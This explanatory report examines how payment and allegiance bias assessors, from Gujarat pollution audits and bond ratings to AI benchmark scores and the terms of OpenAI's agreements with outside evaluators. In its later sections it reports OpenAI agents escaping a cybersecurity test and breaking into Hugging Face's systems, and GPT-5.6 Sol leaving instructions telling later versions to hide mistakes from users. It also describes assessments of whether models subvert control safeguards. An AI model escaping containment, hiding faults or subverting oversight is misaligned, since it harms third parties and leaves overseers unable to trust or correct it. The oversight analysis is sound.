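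Allegiance also depends on the evidence. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises a study in which experts judged the evidence of child witnesses and the police interviews that produced it. The study found that allegiance can, but does not always, influence how experts process evidence, and that it may be more likely when the evidence is not blatantly flawed. In the offender experiment, the effect was weaker on the second tool, the Static-99, which Palo Alto University describes as more structured and less reliant on subjective judgement. Experts seem to have less freedom to favour a side when the answer is obvious or the scoring rules are strict.

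### Auditors who try to be accurate

If assessors were biased only because they chose to please the client, a reward for accuracy should remove the bias. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that tested this idea.

The first study tested 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five accounting problems to which the official rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half imagined that they worked for an outside investor. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time, while those working for the investor did so 21% of the time, a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations. The company's auditors also valued its accounts slightly more favourably, but that difference was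 not statistically significant.

An eight-point gap is modest, but it appeared even though nobody had a real client, fee or relationship to protect. These auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form told them the study was about "Auditor independence and bias".

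The second experiment used 112 members of the public, in groups of four. One person in each group wanted to buy a company and another wanted to sell it, and each had an agent to advise on the price. After giving their advice, the agents privately told the experimenter what they really thought the company was worth. They earned a $3 bonus if their estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value chosen by a panel of finance and accounting professors.

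The bonus did not make the agents neutral. Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents admitted that their role had affected their valuations, but they greatly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by $0.89 million and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million, which together account for about an eighth of the gap.

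Agents worked under one of three kinds of pay: a fixed fee, a share in their client's success, or the chance of more business if the client was pleased. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations, but it did change what they told the client. Only 17% of those hoping for more business endorsed the client's own figure, compared with about half of the others. Two thirds of the changes they suggested made the client's position more extreme, so their disagreement was not a sign of independence.

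In the third experiment, every agent earned the same fixed fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Sellers' agents still gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Agents who never met their client appeared less biased than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. More than half of all agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only a quarter of them were.

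Moore and colleagues conclude that partisan roles distort people's sincere beliefs, so professionals with a conflict of interest may be unable to be objective just by deciding to be. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) had earlier called this "moral seduction", in which conflicts of interest compromise professionals who are often unaware of it.

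There is more reason to be cautious about the finding that pay made no difference. Each experiment had only 56 agents, divided among six combinations of role and condition, so it could have missed a sizeable effect. A $3 bonus may also be too small to make anyone think hard. And an agent who has just argued for a client is closer to an advocate than to an auditor.

The same audit firms in Gujarat became much more honest when their incentives changed. The laboratory result differs most likely because the two groups were doing different things. The Gujarat auditors reported quantities that a machine can measure, and many of them knew, or could have known, that their figures were false. The agents in the laboratory had to judge what a company was worth, and they had come to believe their own answers. Money and checks can stop someone from writing down a false number, but they help less when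 someone cannot tell that their judgement has shifted.

### Bond ratings

Bond rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors, but later began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's made this change before Standard & Poor's, and *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's followed. While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's on average. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

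Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a general improvement in companies' finances cannot easily explain the change. The rise occurred mainly among bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or had weaker credit. This pattern fits a conflict of interest better than it fits the possibility that companies shared more information with the agency once they paid for ratings, in which case the higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate.

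Two later studies that Duflo and colleagues cite also suggest that payment biases assessors. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the difference between them predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same employer, so closeness to the sale affected accuracy.

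### Sponsored drug trials

*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a systematic review for Cochrane, examined studies that had compared industry-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Sponsored studies more often reported that the product worked and more often reached favourable conclusions. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference.

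Sponsored trials may be favourable more often partly because companies have good reason to pay for trials of the products they expect to succeed. Suppose that 60% of the products in sponsored trials work, compared with 50% in other trials, and that every trial is run honestly and gives the right answer 80% of the time. Then 56% of sponsored trials and 50% of the others will be favourable, a ratio of 1.12 without any bias.

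Sponsors can also skew the published evidence from well-run trials in their favour by comparing their drug with a weak alternative or by leaving unwelcome trials unpublished. Neither tactic requires investigators to falsify anything, and a checklist that examines one published trial at a time could miss both. The association between sponsorship and results is therefore a good reason to ask who paid, but it does not measure how much dishonesty the payment caused.

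### Evidence that payment matters less

In company auditing, *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between whether a struggling client also bought other services from its auditor and the auditor's willingness to warn that the client might fail. One possible explanation is that an auditor who misses an impending collapse can damage its reputation, lose other clients and face lawsuits.

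Such studies compare auditors who depend heavily on a client with auditors who depend less on one. They have no comparison group of auditors whom the client neither chose nor paid, and in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. If every auditor shaded their reports by the same amount, a comparison of fees would not detect it. In Gujarat, researchers had to create an alternative to direct hiring to show how large the shared bias was. The null results on fees still suggest that a bigger fee does not buy a proportionally bigger favour.

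Reputation had some value even in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues found, in separate work, some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge higher prices. They also suggest that a market with few audit firms may produce better audits, presumably because each firm has more to lose. But they add that recent American experience shows that even very concentrated markets don't keep reports reliable without a regulator. The rating agencies, a small group of well-known firms, are one example.

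### From factories to AI models

These studies support three separate mechanisms of bias: selection, payment and identification with a side. Neal's survey provides evidence of self-selection by experts, and the Gujarat system shows what happens when clients choose their assessors. The bond ratings are the best evidence for an effect of payment, because one agency's source of income changed while its rival's stayed the same. Identification with a side has the strongest experimental support, since Murrie and colleagues produced it with a short conversation and equal fees. A fixed fee from a neutral source addresses payment but not necessarily the other two mechanisms.

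Applying any of the percentages to AI would be a mistake, partly because a textile plant in Gujarat had far less power over its auditor than an AI developer would have over its assessor. An audit team there could take up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost one client lost about 7% of its work. An assessor with four equally important AI developers as clients would lose 25%. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

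Skilled assessors are scarce, which could protect strict ones, because a developer that rejects one may struggle to find a credible replacement. But in such a small field, assessors and developers have years to form the attachments that the laboratory experiments tried to create in a few minutes.

The hardest difference to overcome is that AI evaluation has no settled measure of the truth. The Gujarat colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same equipment as the auditors, and any large discrepancy counted against the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues describe methods for evaluating AI as still maturing, and a second team may find a weakness the first team missed because the second is cleverer or luckier.

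Suppose an honest assessor finds a real weakness half the time, and an equally good team repeats the test independently. In 25% of cases, the second team will find a weakness that the first assessor did not report, even though the first hid nothing. If the first assessor conceals half of what they find, the figure rises to 37.5%. Distinguishing the honest assessor from the concealing one with reasonable confidence would take about 100 repeat tests, all on models known to have a weakness. Duflo and colleagues had over 1,000 pairs of readings to compare. For an assessor who tests only a few frontier models a year, collecting enough repeat tests to show bias this way could take decades.

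The forensic experiment would be easier to copy. Researchers could give evaluators the same test transcripts, tell some that the developer had hired them and others that a critic or a government had, and compare their conclusions about release. They could also add a neutral group, which the original lacked. Much of an AI evaluator's work is judging how a model might behave outside the test, so allegiance may bias AI evaluators at least as much as it biased scores on the psychopathy checklist.

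## How have interests affected published results on AI models?

Researchers know much less about how interests affect AI evaluation than about how they affect pollution audits or court testimony. The best-documented cases concern benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Developers advertise high benchmark scores, but they would usually prefer low scores on tests for dangerous abilities, so tactics that exaggerate a model's skill on a benchmark could also be used to hide a danger.

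Unlike the Gujarat experiment on pollution audits, none of the studies of these cases randomised who paid for an evaluation. They can show that a company had an interest in the results and an opportunity to influence them, and sometimes estimate how much it could gain by doing so, but they cannot isolate the effect of payment.

### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, nearly all of them private. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The research institute Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. It could read all 300 and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems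 with anyone else.

Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only in time for the December launch of OpenAI's o3 model. Epoch then named OpenAI as its sponsor, but did not explain until later that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* cites a claim that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems did not know about OpenAI's role even after the o3 launch. Epoch conceded that its contract had never prevented it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor.

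In the online discussion of the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that the problems would not be used in training. Outsiders cannot check such a promise, and it does not rule out other uses, such as testing several versions of a model on the problems and releasing the one that scores highest.

OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems, when the previous best was 2%. In Epoch AI's own test the following April, the released model solved about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power per question, and it may have tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The released model may also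 have differed from the one OpenAI tested in December.

The gap looks more like the result of a favourable set-up, which a developer can choose without cheating, than of leaked answers. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's test too, so a model that had memorised them should have done well in both tests.

### Did access to the answers help?

The held-out problems allow a more direct check. If OpenAI's models had learned from the solutions OpenAI has, they should do better on those problems than on the held-out ones. Epoch has published separate results for the two sets for three models, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

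| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did worse on the problems that OpenAI had, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on the problems that weren't held out, but with only 53 held out, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points worse to 25 points better. The results therefore show no clear sign of a leak, but they don't rule out one worth several points. OpenAI can also read the held-out questions in Tiers 1–3, so it could have worked out the answers itself.

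The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier. Epoch could check by comparing the scores of rival developers' models on the same two groups. Those developers had access to neither group, so any gap in their models' scores would measure the difference in difficulty. An advantage that only OpenAI's models had would be much stronger evidence of a leak than anything in the table.

Ordinary mistakes may have distorted the scores more than OpenAI's access did. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the institute corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, together 42% of the set. These mistakes need not have favoured OpenAI, but rival developers had little chance of finding them because they could not see the private problems.

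### Scores that anyone can repeat

Developers seem to report more reliable scores on tests that outsiders can easily repeat. Epoch AI ran eight models, one per developer, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compared the results with the developers' published scores. No published score differed significantly from Epoch's, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

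Seven of the eight scores came from the developers. Six of these were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points, small enough to be due to chance. The largest difference was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A developer could have overstated its score by about four points, and in some cases six, without the individual comparison showing a statistically significant difference.

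The two scores could also agree even if the model had seen the questions in training, in which case both would be too high. The comparison is therefore good evidence that these developers reported what they measured, but much weaker evidence that the measurement was sound.

### Meta's 27 private versions

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. A statistical method then converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models in a single month before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, while academic laboratories tested none. Developers could withdraw the versions that did badly and publish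 the rating of the best.

Part of the benefit is luck, because one of several equally good versions will happen to attract more favourable votes. After 3,000 votes, a rating has a typical random error of about 6 points, so the highest rating among 27 identical versions would be about 13 points too high on average. If the versions differ, the developer also gains by finding the one that voters like best.

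Singh and colleagues tried to measure both effects by entering models from Cohere, where the lead researchers worked. Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. A developer that published the higher-rated model of each pair would have gained about 9 points over the average of the first pair and 19 over the average of the second.

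They also simulated testing more versions, but reported the results inconsistently. The main text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, while a summary box reports about 100 points from testing only ten. The first figure implies that the versions' ratings typically vary by about 27 points, and the second by about 65.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the Arena's operator, LMArena, objects that the researchers chose the spread of ratings in this part of the study arbitrarily, and that this choice determined the size of the gain. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. Those 11 points are close to the 14 that luck alone would produce with 50 identical versions. LMArena attributes any larger gain to real improvement and considers it useful for a developer to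 find its best model.

The operator is probably right that luck matters less as new votes come in, and that its critics overstated the gain in their summary. But new votes do not remove the advantage of choosing from 27 versions when a competitor has entered only one. The version that wins the most votes may also be worse for other purposes. Singh and colleagues point out that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use. They had no access to the private ratings, so Meta's actual gain remains unknown.

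LMArena also denied favouritism. It said that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues had already addressed the last point in part. They counted four private versions from Cohere on the main leaderboard and said that all four belonged to their own experiment.

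Both sides of this dispute had something at stake. Cohere competes with the developers that benefited, and its researchers began to investigate after noticing that the Arena showed one of their models to voters less often than rival models. A disinterested academic might never have looked. Kim's trial model predicts this extra effort from an opponent, but the exaggerated summary shows why an opponent's figures should be checked. Readers could check them here because Singh and colleagues published the simulation's details as well as the headline.

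### What private testing still allows

The operator, now called Arena, has changed some of its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, a rating from private testing remains preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its public release. A developer that launches a model on the site shortly before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical.

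Developers may still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw whichever they like. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every rating, including those of private versions, and to limit how many private versions a company could test at once. Without a public record of the versions tested, readers cannot tell whether a good rating was the best of two or of 27.

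Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's test prompts. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena countered that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions marked by an AI model, so the result does not show that a rating based on human votes would rise as much. The result still suggests that companies with more access can tailor their models to this style of question.

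### Rankers with developers as customers

Arena now earns money from the companies it ranks. Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers for its evaluations. By December 2025 its revenue was running at $30 million a year, according to Mexico Business News' *LMArena Hits US$1.7 Billion Valuation After Series A Round*. Because members of the public cast the votes, Arena has less room to favour a customer than a firm that marks answers itself. It has more discretion over how often voters see each model and how much private testing it allows, both of which Singh and colleagues complained about.

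Other rankers sell training data to developers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) discusses Scale AI, which ranks models on its SEAL leaderboards and has OpenAI and Cohere as customers. Such a company has a financial reason to write tests that suit its customers' models. It could also favour them by accident, if the experts who write the training data later judge the answers and prefer the style they taught. Bansal and Maini say they do not see this effect in the actual SEAL rankings, so their argument is based on the incentive and a laboratory demonstration.

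### AI models as judges

In their demonstration, Bansal and Maini used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of two companies' experts. Each model answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained one copy of a third model, Mistral, on GPT-4o's answers and another copy on Claude's. Both copies responded to 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy's response to each query was better.

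| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o | Preferred the copy trained on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

Changing the judge from GPT-4o to Claude moved the result by almost 12 percentage points. On a chess-style rating scale, the copy trained on Claude's answers went from 7 points behind to 81 points ahead. The two judges had nearly equal ratings on Chatbot Arena at the time, and the result could not benefit either one.

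The experiment cannot show how much each judge contributed to the difference. If the copy trained on Claude's answers really was better 61% of the time, then Claude judged accurately and GPT-4o was biased. If the two copies were equally good, nearly all the bias came from Claude. The forensic experiment with psychologists had the same limitation. Bansal and Maini also cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that language models can recognise their own writing and tend to favour it.

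These results come from one pair of judges and general questions, not safety tests. They matter for release decisions if a developer uses an existing model to mark its successor's test transcripts, because the two models were probably trained on similar data and the judge might overlook faults they share. Having models from several developers mark the same transcripts, with people checking a sample, would show how much the verdict depends on the judge.

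### A simulated market with a paid evaluator

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what might happen if an evaluator depended on developers' money. The simulated market has six developers, 13 benchmarks, 51 customer groups, investors, a regulator and the press, and runs for 40 monthly rounds.

One small experiment compared two markets, one in which the evaluator was a company that charged developers and one in which it had no such business. In the first, developers paid a fee for each version they submitted and kept only the best score. Those that paid also got an early indication of which abilities a new benchmark rewarded. The experiment measured concentration by adding up the squares of the developers' market shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and six equal companies score 0.17.

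In the version where developers followed fixed rules, concentration was 0.041 higher with paid evaluation across 30 runs. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five if payment had no effect. In the version where language models planned the developers' strategies, concentration was 0.029 lower with paid evaluation, but the researchers ran only two pairs of simulations. Dave and colleagues conclude that neither effect is established. The simulation therefore gives no reason to expect that paid evaluation would strengthen or weaken the largest developers.

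In both pairs of runs with language models, paid evaluation slightly widened the gap between benchmark scores and how well the models served customers. This is unsurprising, because the rules let developers publish the best of several noisy scores. The experiment illustrates how an evaluator's business model could distort published scores even if the evaluator marked every submission honestly. It does not test whether payment corrupts an assessor's judgement, because the simulated evaluator never softens a finding to please a client.

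In the main experiment, with language models as planners, hiding all the tests narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on ten benchmarks but widened it on three. One of the three tested clinical reasoning. Its hidden version gave more credit for general reasoning, which the simulated developers had already built up, and less for medical knowledge. These results depend on the scoring weights the researchers chose, and nobody has yet shown the same effects on a real benchmark.

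### Unwelcome results that appeared anyway

Epoch published a test result for o3 that its funder, OpenAI, would not have wanted. The score was less than half of OpenAI's headline figure, and it came out after OpenAI had commissioned further work from the institute. Epoch may have been protecting its reputation, which had just suffered from the late disclosure of OpenAI's funding, or its staff may simply have wanted the right figure to be public. The contract also made it easier to publish the result, because it already gave Epoch the right to publish results for any model. But it let OpenAI control when Epoch could name its sponsor, which delayed that disclosure.

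OpenAI agreed to the held-out problems, which gave outsiders a way to detect cheating. Such a check helps a developer that expects its model to do well, because it makes the score more believable. Agreeing to one is therefore some evidence that a developer is confident in its model, and weaker evidence that it is willing to publish bad results.

A developer's decision to hold back its own model, as Anthropic did in November 2026, is even harder to interpret. A company might do this because it fears lawsuits, because caution attracts customers, or because its leaders believe the model is dangerous, and its announcement could be the same in each case. A case would be more revealing if only the company knew of the danger and it held the model back without seeking credit, but outsiders would rarely hear of one.

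## What terms have AI companies given outside assessors?

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies and publish what they found. The contracts took longer, and the companies and assessors argued over how much the assessors could see and who would have final say over their reports.

### Before and after the September pledges

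Until recently, companies called in outside reviewers only when a model was close to public launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows the terms such a reviewer might get. OpenAI let METR query the final model and a "railfree" version, and read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication.

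In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a 29 September post on its blog, Apollo Research argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo called for embedded assessors with "employee-equivalent access".

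By then Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted much of this in principle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also pledged on 12 September to give them "employee-like access".

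Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty would see and how it would report. The choice was controversial because Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools. The assessors' open letter of September opposes this kind of side business. It also calls for assessors to have broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

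A large consultancy has many other clients, so losing access to one developer's models may hurt it less than it would hurt a small non-profit. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

### Who has the last word on a report

Two people who described the private talks to Reuters said that within weeks of the pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. The two people said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

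Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms until the two sides had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

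These answers dispute only part of the story. A right to approve reports from new firms is a form of editorial control, whatever the reason for it, and it would apply to Faculty if Anthropic counts Faculty as new. OpenAI's answer is also hard to reconcile with METR's June post, which OpenAI had to approve, although OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors may differ from those for ordinary tests.

A developer that can approve the text may delay or block the whole report, while one that can only redact secrets may remove the evidence for a conclusion but not the conclusion itself. Redaction can still do a lot of damage, because the details a company most wants to protect may be the ones that show how risky a model is. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. A contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential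 information without the company's consent, a common term in the technology industry.

The companies also discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second rule would protect secrets but could make assessors more dependent on developers. If it covered a whole organisation, an assessor could work with only one developer and would lose all its embedded work if it fell out with that developer. If it covered only individuals, the assessor would need a separate team for each developer, which is difficult when so few people can do the work.

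### The summer pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had already tried working inside OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building.

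METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report. They agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions. They found several weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

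A reader of the summary therefore could not tell how much of the full report was missing or whether OpenAI had removed anything important. In the same month, OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators could disclose major redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they also said the pilot was never meant to give the public a full view of the system. The pilot was a trial of deep access, which a company may be more willing to grant for the first time if it can keep the details private.

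### Working without a fee

METR takes no money from AI companies, so an unhappy developer cannot cut its funding. But it still depends on them for access, and an investigation after the Hugging Face attack showed how this dependence can affect a report.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood carried out this separate investigation. OpenAI first planned to give them two days on site, but they ended up with six, over three visits. They received a fuller set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They were free to form their own view, but as Mother Jones noted, their report acknowledged that they had too much material to read themselves and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's.

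OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report and suggested other changes. METR and Redwood said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

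That admission shows that the threat of losing access influenced a report by people who took no fee. It is more direct evidence than the general argument that assessors need good relations with developers. Readers know about the influence only because METR and Redwood disclosed it. The admission does not show that any finding was false, or that METR was protecting its own position, since it may have been concerned about future investigations in general.

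### The agreements of 16 November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a research organisation that evaluates AI models for safety risks, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main terms from the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo. Each assessor has a different job:

- Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the safeguards that keep them, or later versions of them, under human control.
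- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing a task well. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two sides have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of monitoring, but not on its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for unwanted behaviour after training.
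- Goodfire will study models' inner workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers find and correct problems.

OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire but not METR or Transluce, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). The table compares the November terms with those of the summer pilot.

| Clause | November agreements | METR–Redwood pilot |
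|---|---|---|
| Who pays | OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire. METR and Transluce charge nothing but may accept computing or API credits. | METR takes no money from developers. |
| Who chooses the assessor's staff | In many cases OpenAI approves each team member. | METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. |
| What assessors may see | Apollo: agreed models, periods and questions. METR: records and saved versions from one training run. Transluce: selected models and tests. Goodfire: models' inner workings during training. | Internal code and documents |
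| Which employees they may interview | Apollo: staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo may suggest names. Transluce: researchers whom OpenAI has approved. | Some technical staff |
| Who controls publication | Apollo writes two public reports. Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models. Goodfire publishes some of what it learns. | OpenAI received the full report. The public got a summary. |
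| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information. In Apollo's case this includes supporting evidence, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. | Sensitive information |
| Whether assessors may disclose redactions | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions. | Not independently |

Apollo's assessment is an advance in the amount of work involved. It will take 24 person-months if all six of Apollo's people work full time, whereas three researchers spent six days on the Hugging Face attack. Apollo is also allowed to discuss redactions, which METR and Redwood could not do after the pilot.

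Two of the assessors, including Goodfire, have interests beyond any fee. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners might still want to please a possible buyer. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. A contractor can make models safer, but Goodfire's findings may do less to reassure the public.

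Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, in January 2026. It offers a tool called Watcher that monitors AI agents, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*. Its tasks at OpenAI include judging whether OpenAI could detect a model's attempt at subversion. A firm with a monitoring product could benefit if developers came to think their own monitoring was inadequate, or it could go easy on a developer that might become a customer. Nothing suggests that either incentive has affected Apollo's assessments. Apollo keeps people with a financial interest in a company away from evaluating it, but this policy covers shareholdings, not sales.

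### What Apollo can check

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The concern has some evidence behind it, as OpenAI has reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions telling later versions to hide mistakes and bad behaviour from users.

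For its work at OpenAI, Apollo needs access that a tester of finished models never gets. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists relevant code and datasets, the results of training runs with rewards and any available reasoning, and the ability to question intermediate versions of a model. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gives an example of why training records matter. If a model does well on a test for resistance to being shut down, it might be safe, or its developer might have trained it to pass that test, and only the training records can show which.

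OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, but that promise is hard to enforce. A training record can contain both a trade secret and an embarrassing failure, and OpenAI could honestly cite the trade secret as its reason for withholding it.

A developer's claims about its own training rely on private information that it cannot show to the public, so outsiders have little reason to believe them. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* proposes that an independent party study the evidence and publish only the conclusion. Apollo thinks such a report can be useful even if the evidence stays secret. Readers who see only the conclusion cannot check it, so they must decide whether to trust Apollo. They have to rely on that trust more when OpenAI redacts more.

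Written evidence is also a greater legal risk to OpenAI now. In the week of the announcement, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company facing such a lawsuit might insist on redactions to protect its position in court as well as its secrets.

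### When an employee tells an assessor something

Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI confirms it in an official statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

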